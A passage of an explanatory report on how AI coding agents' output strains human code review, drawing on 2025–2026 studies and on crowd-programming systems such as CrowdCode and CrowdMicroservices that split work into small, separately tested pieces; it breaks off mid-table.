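# Splitting AI-written code into small, separately tested pieces so that people can review it: what crowd programming shows

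## What is code review for, and why does AI-written code overload it?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before the team accepts it. Most software teams do this daily. They keep their program in a shared collection of files, the codebase, and a programmer who wants to change it first works on a private copy. When the work is ready, the programmer opens a pull request, which is a set of proposed edits with a short description of their purpose. The pull request waits in a queue until colleagues review it. They see the new lines next to the old ones and can comment on any of them, and the author answers and revises, sometimes several times. The reviewers then reject the pull request or approve it. If they approve it, someone merges it, which makes its edits part of the codebase.

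Companies used to review code far more formally. At IBM in the 1970s, Michael Fagan set out a procedure of planning, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), which argues that AI agents now supersede human inspection, reports that this procedure could take up to 3% of a project's total effort. Today, code review is informal and continuous, and takes place in a web tool.

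*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013) found that the main motive for code review at Microsoft was finding defects, but that the reviews themselves were less about defects than people expected. Bacchelli and Bird observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers, and sorted hundreds of review comments by hand. A later Microsoft study, cited in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), found that 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a potential defect. Even a small share of comments can stop an expensive mistake, but the figure shows that reviewers spend much of their effort on something else.

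Code review also gives people a shared understanding of the program. A reviewer who reads a change learns what has happened to the program, so at least two people know. Review also creates accountability, because someone besides the author has agreed to the change and can answer for it when it breaks. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) lists knowledge transfer, team awareness, shared ownership and a record of the reasons for a change among the benefits that researchers have found. When a machine writes the code, better tests might catch more defects, but they don't teach anyone how the program works or make anyone answerable for it.

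### Tests, services and crowds

A pull request usually has to pass automatic tests as well as human review. A unit test is a small program that checks one piece of code in isolation. For a function that adds up the price of a shopping basket, it might supply two items costing 3 and 4 and check that the answer is 7. An integration test checks that several pieces work together. It might fill a basket, pay for it, and confirm that the order exists and the stock has gone down. Many teams run their tests automatically on every pull request, a practice called continuous integration. Passing the tests shows that the code handled the cases someone thought to test.

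Web software also divides naturally into pieces. A large web application often consists of many small programs, called microservices, that send each other requests over a network. One microservice might only store to-do lists. It would answer requests to add a task, mark a task as finished, and return the whole list. Each of these kinds of request, with its defined inputs and outputs, is called an endpoint. Programmers elsewhere in the company only need to know the microservice's interface (what to send to each endpoint and what comes back) and can ignore the code inside.

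In *Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development* (2019), Aghayi, LaToza and colleagues saw this as a way to hand programming to a crowd. Crowdsourcing means giving work to a large and changing group of people outside the organisation, usually online. It works best with microtasks, which are short, self-contained jobs with one clear objective, such as labelling a photograph. From about 2014, researchers tried to build whole programs out of microtasks, which they call microtask programming. In Aghayi and colleagues' system, a client (the team that wants the software) specifies what each endpoint must accept, return and do. Crowd workers then take one behavior at a time, meaning one specific case that a function must handle, and each worker tests and codes it within a few minutes. The worker sees a description, one function and its tests. If that function depends on code nobody has written yet,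 a stub takes the missing code's place and returns a preset answer.

The designers of crowd programming systems split work into small, isolated jobs mainly to make contributing easier for workers, rather than to reduce reviewers' workloads. Newcomers to an open-source project can need weeks to install the tools and learn their way around. With small, isolated jobs, they can contribute almost at once and in parallel.

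Coding agents have shifted the shortage of time from the people who write code to the people who review it. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little human input, such as Claude Code or Codex. If asked to let users sort their tasks by date, an agent will search the codebase, edit the relevant files, run the tests, fix what fails and open a pull request. It doesn't need weeks to get used to a project, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept its changes.

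This report examines a proposal to have coding agents deliver their work the way those crowds did, in small pieces, each covering one function or endpoint and tested on its own. People would then review the pieces, in the hope that a reviewer who can't keep up with an agent's whole output can still judge it one piece at a time.

### How review stands in 2026

Code review used to keep pace with code writing because senior engineers could read code faster than junior engineers could write it, as the software engineer Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review*. Nobody planned this balance, and it ended when agents began writing code faster than senior engineers could read it.

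The most detailed measurement of the result comes from one mid-sized business-software firm. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged per month within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the firm's records to track 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

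It is less certain how much of that doubling AI caused. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026, so AI may or may not have caused it. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them, which adds to the uncertainty. Reviewers have to deal with the extra pull requests whatever the cause.

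The company's total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to about 84%. The remaining human review also became less detailed. The share of pull requests with a human-written review comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half.

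The available measures don't show worse code slipping through, though one would expect it. When a merged change turns out badly, a team can revert it, or undo it with another pull request, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, because reverts miss defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that works today but that nobody will be able to maintain.

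Other figures look much worse. Osmani quotes Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% and merges without any review rose by 31.3% as teams moved from low to high use of AI. Osmani warns that Faros sells products in this market. The flat revert rate comes from researchers with no product to sell, but it is a narrow measure, since a team can respond to an incident by patching the code without reverting anything. Both results could therefore be correct, and the effect on quality remains unsettled.

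Open-source projects have public records of code review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. All were in projects that at least 100 users had starred. About 61% of the pull requests had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 16% showed visible human involvement.

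The low overall review rate for agents' pull requests probably has more to do with which projects the agents were working in than with how reviewers react to AI-written code. In projects where the researchers could compare both kinds, agents' pull requests were reviewed slightly more often than people's (71% against 65%), and humans visibly took part in about 30% of each. In the remaining projects, by subtraction, roughly three quarters of the agents' pull requests went unreviewed. Duma and colleagues had to count a silent approval as no review, because the record doesn't show whether a maintainer who approved without comment had read the code.

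The kind of attention did differ within the same projects. Among pull requests that got any review, humans alone reviewed 25% of those written by humans but only 8% of those written by agents. About a quarter of the comments humans left on agents' work told an AI agent to fix or run something.

These figures may also be out of date. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed projects over time and found that the share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, which is the usual rate for human-written ones. But for 40% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. If that developer counts as the author, agents' code gets independent review less often than human-written code does, but otherwise it gets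 it more often.

The findings so far, whatever their weaknesses, all come from logs. The evidence on what it is like to review AI-written code comes from asking reviewers, so it depends on their memory and mood.

The largest such study is *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, by Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026). It took place at a large, unnamed multinational company where developers have wide access to AI tools. The researchers interviewed 24 developers for 50 minutes each, most of them chosen for their heavy reviewing load. In July and August 2026, they then surveyed a random sample of developers who had recently commented on code and got 2,590 usable responses. To keep the questionnaire short, they put different questions to different people, so between 242 and 317 respondents answered each question about what had changed since AI-assisted writing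 arrived. The table gives a selection of the results. For each question, the remaining respondents saw no change.

| What the reviewer met | Happens at least half the time | More than before AI | Less than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change that was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| An author who could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
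| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Code that was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| No evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| A description without the needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |

Oversized changes are the most common complaint and show the most lopsided trend. Subtly wrong code is less common but worse. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but would also have broken the way nearly everyone views their mail. The team noticed only after merging it. A change like that can pass its tests and look fine to anyone who reads only the changed lines.

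The results at the bottom of the table are the opposite. Reviewers more often said that descriptions had improved than that they had got worse, presumably because an agent writes one every time and a hurried human often doesn't. Yet more of them also meet authors who can't explain what they have submitted. Interviewees gave a plausible explanation for both findings. The description covers what the change does but not why, and when the reviewer asks, the author replies that the AI did it that way.

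Overall, 56% of respondents said that keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews had become harder, while 22% said it had become easier. About 82% of all respondents had personally used AI to review code, and most of those who answered the question thought it had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). But Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI for review and less difficulty keeping up. On one measure, those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty. The most likely explanation is that overloaded people turn to AI for help, which would hide a modest benefit in a survey like this one. The result therefore doesn't show that AI review fails to help, but it is evidence against the idea that AI review has already solved the problem.

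A smaller survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), covered 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Of these practitioners, 77.8% said the number of pull requests needing review had risen since AI-authored ones became common in their projects. Of the 128 usable answers about differences in effort, 43% described strain or frustration at having to do debugging and checking that the contributor had skipped. One respondent complained that a pull request might save its author ten minutes but take an hour of the reviewer's time.

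Rahman and colleagues also asked respondents whether they would accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed all its automatic tests. For a refactoring, which is meant to reorganise code without changing its behavior, 52.3% would probably accept one from a human and 19.7% one from an AI. The true gap is likely smaller, because the AI question always came second and asked about additional *human* explanation. Still, respondents were less willing to accept AI-written changes for all eight types of change in the survey, including documentation updates. The respondents were volunteers from repositories and LinkedIn, and people with a grievance are more likely to respond. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how common the trouble is, but it is more useful for understanding why a pull request is hard to review.

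### Volume, size and missing intent

The complaints in these surveys have at least three separate causes. Each reviewer has more code to read, each change is larger, and the reason for the change is often missing. People tend to combine these into "AI writes too much code", which makes it hard to see what a remedy would do.

Volume is the total amount of code that arrives per hour of reviewing time. He and colleagues provide enough numbers to separate it roughly from size. At the level of AI use their company had reached by April 2026, they estimate that a developer opened about 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and changed about 2.2 times as many lines. That makes the average pull request about a quarter larger, so most of the additional code came in as *more* pull requests. (The company-wide median grew faster, from 35 to 61 lines, but that figure also picks up changes common to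 all developers.)

Splitting the work does not directly reduce the amount of code to review. If a 600-line pull request is split into ten of 60 lines, reviewers still have 600 lines to read, now with ten descriptions, ten approvals and up to ten interruptions. Small pieces might reduce the load indirectly, if more people can share the reviewing or if good tests make it safe to leave some pieces unread. Either condition could fail even if the work is split perfectly.

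The size of each change is a separate problem. To review a change properly, a reviewer has to keep in mind what the code did before, what it does now and what else depends on it, and past a certain size most people give up and skim. Advice to break up large pull requests is much older than coding agents. Researchers disagree about whether agents' pull requests are generally larger than people's, and Agarwal and colleagues cite studies on both sides. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median agent pull request after the target was set was 66 lines, compared with 41 for people's. In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, 51% of respondents said they would be more likely to put off or skip a very large AI-authored pull request if it had no clear division into parts.

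This is the only one of these difficulties that splitting addresses directly, and how much it helps depends on where the code is split. If ten pieces rely on one another in ways that none of them shows, each may be easy to approve even though the whole is wrong. The mail bug shows how that can happen even within a single fix.

Reviewers also need to know what a change was supposed to achieve, or they can't judge whether it is right. A person who wrote the code can tell them. An agent reasons about its task too, but Osmani observes that the tools usually discard that reasoning once the code exists. Even if it were kept, the reasoning would only cover how to carry out the task. A human has to judge whether the task was worth doing, and possibly no human did. Osmani quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code" when reviewing an agent's pull request.

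Reviewers seem to mind a missing explanation more than a large change. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, the most common reason for putting off an AI-authored pull request was a vague or generic description, which 65% of respondents selected. Of the 195 substantive answers about how communication had changed, 38% mentioned missing intent or context. The researchers distinguish correctness from what they call reviewability. A change can be correct and still be hard to review if nobody explains what it is for, how it was tested or who will maintain it. They call the work this leaves for the reviewer "reviewability debt".

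The polish of AI-written code makes the gap harder to notice. Agarwal and colleagues, who built a theory of AI-era review from thousands of blog posts and forum threads, argue that this polish lowers the reviewer's guard, and they treat it as a separate problem from the code's volume and lost intent. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the software engineering researcher Spinellis adds a reason why reviewers may not realise they have misunderstood the code. Programmers who misunderstand a system usually find out when they try to change it by hand and fail. But a reviewer who misunderstands an AI-written change that has passed its tests can approve it, and nothing will reveal the mistake. Spinellis argues from general psychology, not from an experiment on code reviewers, but the mechanism is credible and fits what interviewees report about subtly wrong code.

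Splitting code into smaller pieces doesn't restore the intent behind it. It could even make that intent harder to see, since a reviewer may understand what one 60-line function does without knowing why the application needs it. The crowd-programming systems partly addressed this by requiring the client to write down what every endpoint should do before any worker started. If agents worked from a specification like that, reviewers could check the code against it. But the benefit would come from the specification, and a team could write one for a single large pull request just as well.

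## How did crowd programming split a program into microtasks?

Crowds wrote and edited text before they wrote programs. With text, a designer could plan the whole sequence of tasks before any worker started. Soylent, an add-in for Microsoft Word, sent a writer's paragraphs to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for jobs that take a few minutes and pay a few cents. In *Soylent*, Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) estimated that roughly 30% of these workers' output on open-ended jobs was poor, so they split each edit into three stages, called find, fix and verify.

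To shorten a paragraph, Soylent first asked ten workers to mark passages that could be cut, and kept any passage that at least a fifth of them had marked. Five workers then each proposed a shorter version of each passage. Five others, who had written none of these versions, voted to remove those that contained mistakes or changed the meaning. Soylent separated finding from fixing because a lazy worker who could choose what to fix would always choose the easiest passage.

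In a trial, the voters caught 19 of 37 ungrammatical rewrites and also threw out 15 sound ones. Sometimes two edits made sense alone but clashed. For example, one technical sentence described two parts of a number in the same way, each with a phrase followed by a short name in brackets. One worker cut the bracketed name from one half, and another cut the phrase from the other half. Neither worker could have known that the two halves would no longer match.

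In CrowdForge, another system for text, workers did some of the dividing themselves. They broke a large job into parts, did each part, then merged the results. For an encyclopedia article, one worker wrote an outline, others each collected a fact for one of its headings, and another turned those facts into a paragraph.

LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues, in *Microtask Programming* (2018), argue that systems like these assume someone can list every microtask at the start. That is a little unfair to CrowdForge, where the number of tasks depended on the outline. But the person requesting the article still fixed the kinds of task and their order in advance, which isn't possible in programming. A programmer writing code to save a to-do item may realise halfway through that the date needs checking, and that the check should be a separate function. The new function needs tests, and if one fails, someone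 has to find out why. Nobody could have listed that debugging task at the start, because neither the function nor the test existed yet.

One way around this is for a person to write each task as the need arises. In an earlier system called Collabode, a programmer did this by describing small jobs in prose for other people to do. The programmer had to answer questions and check every contribution in detail, and the code often contained subtle bugs that were hard to find by reading it. LaToza and his coauthors concluded that when jobs are this short, a manager spends longer writing and checking them than doing the work alone. People who review coding agents' output now make much the same complaint.

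The alternative was to have software work out, from the current state of the code, what needed doing next.

### CrowdCode: one function or one test at a time

CrowdCode was the first system to build programs this way. *Microtask Programming* (LaToza, Towne and colleagues, 2014) introduced it, and the 2018 paper, which has almost the same title, describes a revised version. In both versions, workers wrote JavaScript in a web browser, with nothing to install.

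To start a project, the client wrote a request listing the functions the finished code had to offer, with a name, prose description, inputs and output for each. The client also defined the data types by stating what each kind of data contains. In a drawing program, for example, a screen position would need a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. In the 2018 version, the request also included acceptance tests, which the client would use to decide whether the result was good enough.

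The crowd did much of the work, but LaToza and colleagues left the data types to the client. They reasoned that good data types require an understanding of the whole program, which no worker had. Changing a data type later could also mean changing every function and test that used it.

The software treated the growing program as a network of artifacts, each a function or a test. It recorded which other functions each function called and which tests belonged to it. Every microtask concerned exactly one artifact. The designers chose the function as their unit because programmers already call functions based on their descriptions, without reading the code inside.

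Smaller units would have let more people work at once, but each person would have had to learn something about the code before working on it. In *A Vision of Crowd Development* (2015), LaToza and van der Hoek called the balance between small tasks and sufficient context a fundamental question, and expected that only trial and error would settle it.

The 2018 version had eight kinds of microtask.

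| Microtask | What the worker saw | What the worker produced |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a function | The function, its description and the data types | Code, notes on code still to write, or requests for new functions |
| Search for a function to reuse | A request for a new function and the code that made it | An existing function that would do, or the answer that none exists |
| Describe a function | The same request and the surrounding code | A name, inputs, an output and a description |
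| Write a call | The requesting function and the description of the one it needs | Code that uses the needed function |
| List test cases | The function's description | Cases to test, in prose |
| Write a test | One of those cases and the function's description | A unit test |
| Debug a test failure | The function, the tests it passes and one that it fails | A fix, or a report that the test is wrong |
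| Review | Another worker's contribution and what that worker had seen | A rating and comments |

To generate these tasks, the software tracked whether each function had a description, whether it was finished, and whether it failed any tests. If a function had no description, the software created a task to write one. If it was unfinished, the software created a task to continue it. Once the function was finished, the software ran its tests and created a debugging task for each failure. Work on the function stopped when it had a description, was finished and passed all its tests, though a later change could restart the work.

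Workers could mark missing code in a function with a note in plain language, which the next person would replace. The software used these notes to detect that the function was unfinished. In the 2018 study, one function in a drawing program had to handle four commands: move an element, draw a line, draw a freehand shape and draw a rectangle. The first worker wrote the code for moving and left a one-line note for each of the other three. A second reorganised the function, and a third wrote the missing code. Because of the notes, none of them had to finish the function or explain it to the others.

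Workers could also ask for functions that didn't exist, and one line of code making such a request could create work for half a dozen people. Someone who needed a helper function wrote a short request for it in the code and moved on. Another worker then checked whether an existing function already did the job. If none did, a third worker wrote a description of the new function. This created the usual tasks to write and test it, along with one to replace the request in the original function with a working call.

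As soon as a function had a description, the software created separate tasks for writing it and for listing the cases its tests should cover. Different workers could do these at the same time. The designers wanted a second person's view of what the function should do, but both people worked from the same short description and might interpret it differently.

### Locks and stubs

CrowdCode used locks to stop workers from overwriting each other's changes. While one worker had a task on a function, nobody else could get a task on it, and further tasks for that function waited in a queue. In an ordinary project, anyone can edit any file, and conflicts appear when someone tries to merge a pull request. The locks prevented two people from submitting competing versions of the same function, but workers could still make incompatible assumptions in different functions.

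The designers had first tried larger tasks that covered several functions. A debugging task, for example, would stay open until someone had traced the bug to a particular function. But other workers were changing those functions, so it became hard to tell whether anyone had found the bug or it had disappeared on its own. Limiting each task to one locked artifact avoided the problem.

A lock also lets one slow worker hold up everyone waiting for that function. In an informal trial of an early version, one worker spent 66 minutes on a single editing task. The 2014 version only reminded workers after eight minutes to submit what they had. The 2018 version took the task away after ten minutes and discarded the work. It also prevented any edit from lengthening a function by more than ten statements. The stated purpose of this limit was to contain the damage a bad contribution could do, but it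 also gave reviewers less to read.

Debugging was the hardest activity to confine to one function, because the function that fails a test is often not the one with the bug. A programmer normally follows the calls from one function to the next to find the bug. CrowdCode's workers couldn't do that, so they used stubs in place of the functions being called.

In an example from LaToza and colleagues, a function calls another function, "add", with the numbers -1 and 2. A worker debugging the first function sees that "add" has returned -1 instead of 1. The worker can't open "add", but can replace the returned value with a stub, in this case 1, and run the tests again. If the tests now pass, the bug is probably in "add". When the worker submits, the software turns the stub into a new test that checks whether "add" returns 1 for -1 and 2. The test fails, which creates a debugging task for whoever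 works on "add" next. A bug could be traced through a chain of functions this way without anyone seeing more than one of them.

For that to work, a test had to be able to detect any mistake that mattered, so functions in the 2014 version could only take inputs and return an output. They couldn't draw on the screen or change data that other functions shared.

### How review entered the workflow

The first CrowdCode had no review. Its designers relied on tests, and on workers to report any test that was wrong. The 2018 version added a review after every task except searching for reusable functions and fixing failing tests. A second worker rated each contribution from one to five. The system accepted contributions that scored four or five. If the score was lower, it created a new copy of the task for a different worker, with the first attempt and the reviewer's explanation attached.

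LaToza and colleagues worried about bad reviews as well as bad code, so a reviewer couldn't discard a contribution outright. The next worker saw both the code and the criticism, and could decide that the reviewer was wrong.

Soylent had dealt with unreliable workers by collecting several answers and putting them to a vote. According to LaToza and van der Hoek, this works poorly for programming because many different pieces of code can be valid answers to the same request. CrowdCode instead had one person write something and others improve it in turn, so each review depended on one person's judgement, as when one colleague approves a pull request.

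### CrowdMicroservices: one behavior from test to code

The next system, CrowdMicroservices, kept the locks, stubs and automatic task generation but divided the work differently. Aghayi, LaToza and colleagues saw two weaknesses in the earlier design. The person who wrote a function and the person who tested it could interpret its description differently. Workers also couldn't run their code, so they submitted mistakes they would otherwise have noticed, and these took other people longer to fix.

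The new system therefore gave all the work on one behavior to one person. It replaced the eight kinds of task with two, implementing a behavior and reviewing someone else's implementation. Implementing a behavior had five steps.

1. The worker reads the function's description, code and existing tests, and picks one behavior that nobody has implemented yet.
2. The worker writes a unit test for that behavior and runs it. It should fail, and if it passes, the behavior already exists and the worker picks another.
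3. The worker writes the code.
4. The worker runs all the function's tests and debugs any failures. Pointing at an expression shows the value it had during the test, and a stub can stand in for any function that isn't ready.
5. The worker submits the result, within 15 minutes of starting.

Workers were advised to do the second step before the third, but some wrote the code first. The tests also did not have to pass. In pilot studies, Aghayi and colleagues had rejected any submission that contained errors, and workers spent the whole 15 minutes trying to fix the last problem, then lost all their work when the time ran out. The final version accepted unfinished work and left the reviewer to say what was wrong. The tests were meant to help the worker and inform the reviewer, and only the reviewer could reject a submission.

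The software turned each endpoint in the client's request into a function and generated one task to start it. Each submission led to a review, and each review led to another task on the same function, until a worker ticked a box to say that no behaviors remained. The lock allowed only one person at a time to work on a function. Aghayi and colleagues suggest that a service with 1,000 behaviors might occupy 1,000 workers at once, though they warn that some tasks would have to wait for others. With these locks, however, the number of workers active at once can't exceed the number of functions.

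### One endpoint from request to deployment

Aghayi and colleagues explain the process with an invented client, Bob, who wants to add a to-do list to his app as soon as possible. He decides to build the visible part himself and have a crowd build the service that stores the tasks.

Bob starts by filling in a request form. He describes the project briefly, defines what a to-do item consists of, and lists his endpoints. For an endpoint that saves a new item, for example, he gives a name, the inputs with their types, the type of the result, and a description of everything the endpoint has to do. In the request that a real crowd later received, one line required the code to store the item in the database. Another required it to produce an error unless the due date followed the pattern "MM/DD/YY,HH:MM". Each such line is a behavior that a worker can pick up.

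When Bob submits the form, the software creates an empty function for each endpoint and a task to begin work on it. Bob goes back to his own half of the app, where he can already write code that sends requests to the service because he has specified its interface.

A worker named Alice logs in, reads a short tutorial and asks for a task. The software assigns her a random one, which she may skip. She picks a behavior that involves checking a function's inputs, writes a test, writes the code and finds that one test fails. She finds the mistake by inspecting the values in her code, corrects it, sees all the tests pass, and submits.

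The software then gives a review task to another worker, Oliver. He sees the function's description, its tests, and Alice's code with the changes from the previous version marked. He notices that her code checks only the date, although the description requires it to check every input. The tests passed because Alice wrote her test with the same misunderstanding as her code. Oliver finds the gap by comparing her work with the client's description, so he doesn't need to know anything else about the service.

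Oliver gives her two stars out of five. Any rating from one to three requires an explanation and creates a repair task, and the worker who gets that task sees the explanation. A rating of four or five accepts the code, and a comment is optional. Ratings also count toward a public leaderboard. Authors earn two points for each star, while reviewers earn five points for each review, whatever they write. Authors therefore have a reason to be careful, but reviewers earn nothing extra for taking their time.

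A third worker, Jon, takes on the date format. He thinks the check is complicated enough to need its own function, so he creates one with a name, inputs and a description, and calls it from the function he is working on. He doesn't write the new function's code, so it returns nothing and his tests fail. Jon opens the stub editor and enters the answer that the new function should return for the date in his test. From then on, whenever the tests run, the software intercepts that call and supplies Jon's answer. The tests pass and he submits his work.

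Jon's passing tests show only that his function would work if the date check behaved as he imagines, since nobody has written the date check yet. Once he submits, the software creates the new function and a task to start on it. The worker who gets that task sees Jon's description of the date check and the description of the function that needs it, but not Jon's code. The date check then goes through its own rounds of tests, code and review, like any endpoint. In the real study, a worker split off a date check in a very similar way, and it was the only new function that the crowd created for itself.

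Saving the item requires a database, so CrowdMicroservices supplied a few ready-made commands for storing, updating and deleting items. While workers developed the code, these commands used an imitation database in the browser, which the software emptied after every test. In the finished service, the same commands used a real database.

When no tasks remain, Bob presses a button to publish the service. The software gathers all the functions into one project, adds the code that lets each endpoint receive requests over the web, and puts the result on a hosting site. The to-do list in Bob's app now works. In CrowdCode, the client was supposed to run acceptance tests on the finished code before using it. CrowdMicroservices' published workflow goes straight from the last microtask to deployment, with no step for reading the assembled program or testing its endpoints together, though a careful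 client could do both.

### What the client decided and what the reviewer saw

By the time Alice logged in, Bob had already made most of the decisions that shape a program:

- that this part of the app should be a separate service, and what it was for
- which endpoints it would have
- what each endpoint would accept and return
- how each endpoint should behave, including what should happen when an input was wrong
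- what information a to-do item would contain.

The system's designers had chosen the programming language and the way to store data, among other things. The crowd could choose how to write the code inside each function and when to split off a new one.

In *Large-Scale Microtask Programming*, Aghayi (2020) argues that microservices suit crowd work because describing one gives the crowd the specification it needs. In 2014, LaToza and his coauthors had called writing such a specification a significant burden on the client, and suggested that the client and the crowd develop the request together. In these systems, the tasks could be small and independent because the client did the design work first.

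This preparation also made the reviewer's job much smaller than ordinary code review. Oliver only had to decide whether one small change worked as described, not whether the service needed this endpoint or whether a to-do item should have a due date.

The reviewer could decide nothing beyond that, because the review task showed him only one function, its description, its tests and the data types it used. The project's front page listed short descriptions of the other functions, but the task didn't include their code. Suppose Jon's function calls a date check that he expects to answer yes or no, but the worker who writes the check makes it raise an error for a bad date. Jon's reviewer sees a sensible call and a passing test, in which the stub returns yes or no. The other reviewer sees a date check that rejects bad dates and passes its tests. If Jon's description of the check didn't say how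 to report a bad date, both reviewers could give five stars.

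## What did the crowds build, and how much reviewing did it take?

Researchers tried CrowdCode and CrowdMicroservices on four small programs: the rules of checkers, the core of a drawing program, a to-do list service and the back end of an online shop. The largest crowd had twelve people, and the longest session lasted five hours. These trials are too small to show how a real software project would go, but the researchers logged nearly everything the workers did, so it is possible to estimate how much effort the reviewing took.

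### Checkers and a drawing program

For the first trial of CrowdCode, in 2014, LaToza and colleagues recruited twelve people from their own university, all with graduate-level training in computing or a related field. On average they had less than two years' experience in industry and about seven months' experience with JavaScript. Each sat in a separate room, so they could communicate only through the software. After a tutorial, they spent about 75 minutes coding the rules of checkers, starting from a request that described two functions and a few data types.

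In 14.25 person-hours, the crowd wrote 480 lines of code in 16 functions, plus 61 unit tests, but did not finish the game. This version had no reviews, and testing took up much of the session. Listing and writing tests took an estimated six hours, or slightly less, compared with three and a half hours for writing functions. These estimates multiply the number of tasks of each kind by their average length.

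LaToza and his coauthors thought the crowd had probably produced less per person-hour than ordinary programmers would have, though they had no comparison group. They thought lower productivity would be acceptable if microtasks attracted people who would otherwise contribute nothing. Eleven of the twelve participants said they would be more likely to contribute to an open-source project that worked this way.

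LaToza and colleagues tested the 2018 version, which included reviews, with 14 developers in four countries who had worked in industry for between two months and twelve years. They divided the developers into a crowd of six and a crowd of eight. Each crowd spent five hours on the same task, writing four functions for a drawing program and whatever else those functions needed.

Together the two crowds completed 1,008 microtasks. They wrote 490 lines of code in 22 functions, 14 of which the workers had thought of themselves. They also wrote 149 unit tests totaling 2,920 lines, about six lines of test for every line of code. Neither crowd finished, so the researchers measured how close each had come by writing a set of hidden tests and repairing each program until it passed. The program by the crowd of six needed 7 changed lines and 6 new ones. The crowd of eight had left two functions unwritten,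 and its program needed 33 changed lines and 69 new ones.

The larger crowd got less done, though with only two crowds this could be chance. The crowd of six spent about 25 of its 30 hours on tasks it submitted, while the crowd of eight spent about 19 of its 40. The remaining time went on instructions, surveys, abandoned tasks and waiting for tasks. The published figures don't separate these, but waiting may partly explain the larger crowd's lower output. In the checkers trial, some workers had sat idle at the start because two functions didn't generate enough tasks for twelve people.

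Reviewing took more time than any other kind of task. The crowds completed 487 reviews, which took 16.2 of the 44 hours they spent on submitted work, or 37%. Editing functions took 17%. The typical review lasted less than a minute and a half. Reviewers found typing errors, missing test cases, tests that were themselves wrong, and misused data types. The software sent 164 tasks back for someone else to redo, about one for every three reviews. One worker was confident in the result because "every bit of code was checked by at least three people".

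Some of this reviewing was needed because the workers were inexperienced. Their first contributions got an average rating of 2.8 out of 5, and 78% were sent back for another worker to redo. Even later on, when workers tried a new kind of task, the median completion time rose from about one and a half minutes to five and a half, and the median rating fell from 5 to 3. With eight kinds of task and only five hours, people were beginners at something for much of the session. A longer project would presumably need fewer repeats.

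### A to-do list that mostly worked

Workers using CrowdMicroservices had only two kinds of task to learn. Aghayi and colleagues tested it with nine people, seven of them graduate students. The participants' JavaScript experience ranged from two months to six years. All nine took part in a two-and-a-half-hour session, and five came back for a two-hour session. The request described twelve endpoints, including ones for creating, changing, fetching and archiving to-do items.

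The crowd submitted 175 implementation tasks and 175 reviews. The finished service had 13 functions, with 216 lines of code and 397 lines of tests. On average, each implementation task added a little over one line of code and two lines of tests to the final program. A typical task took about four minutes to write and two and a half to review.

Aghayi and his coauthors then ran 34 hidden checks, one for each behavior they had identified in the request, and the service passed 27. A missing condition in one function caused four of the seven failures. The other three came from behaviors that the crowd got wrong or left out. After the researchers fixed these defects, the service passed every check, and they built a working to-do app on top of it.

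This was the most complete program any of the crowds produced, though it was also very simple. The missing condition is still a little worrying, because every submission to that function had gone to a reviewer. The logs show how much reviewing took place, but none of the four studies measured how often reviewers missed a bug or rejected sound code.

Even the number of rejections is uncertain here, because the paper's figures disagree. In one place it reports that reviewers accepted 85% of implementation tasks in the first session and 40% in the second. The first session had 112 of these tasks, so 85% would be about 95 acceptances, and the second session would add about 25. Elsewhere the paper puts the total at 82 acceptances in 175 reviews. Reviewers therefore rejected either about three in ten contributions or more than half of them. (The paper also describes workers as skipping implementation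 tasks about ten times as often as reviews, while its table shows 61 skips against 14.)

If the acceptance rate really did fall between sessions, the order of the work may be why. Several workers said they picked the easiest behaviors first, such as checking whether an input was empty. That left harder ones, such as enforcing the date format, for the second session.

### Seven people against one

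*A controlled experiment on the impact of microtasking on programming* (Aghayi and LaToza, 2022) compared crowds with people programming in the usual way, which none of the trials above did. The experiment randomly assigned 28 developers to groups. Half of them formed two crowds of seven and used CrowdMicroservices. The other 14 each worked alone with their preferred tools.

The crowds and the solo programmers all had 205 minutes to build the same part of an online shop. The crowds received descriptions of nine endpoints in a request. The solo programmers received the same descriptions as items in a project's to-do list, along with an existing project of 2,035 lines to add their code to. The researchers had written a hidden test for each of 39 behaviors in the descriptions. The table gives the averages.

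| | Crowd of seven | One person alone |
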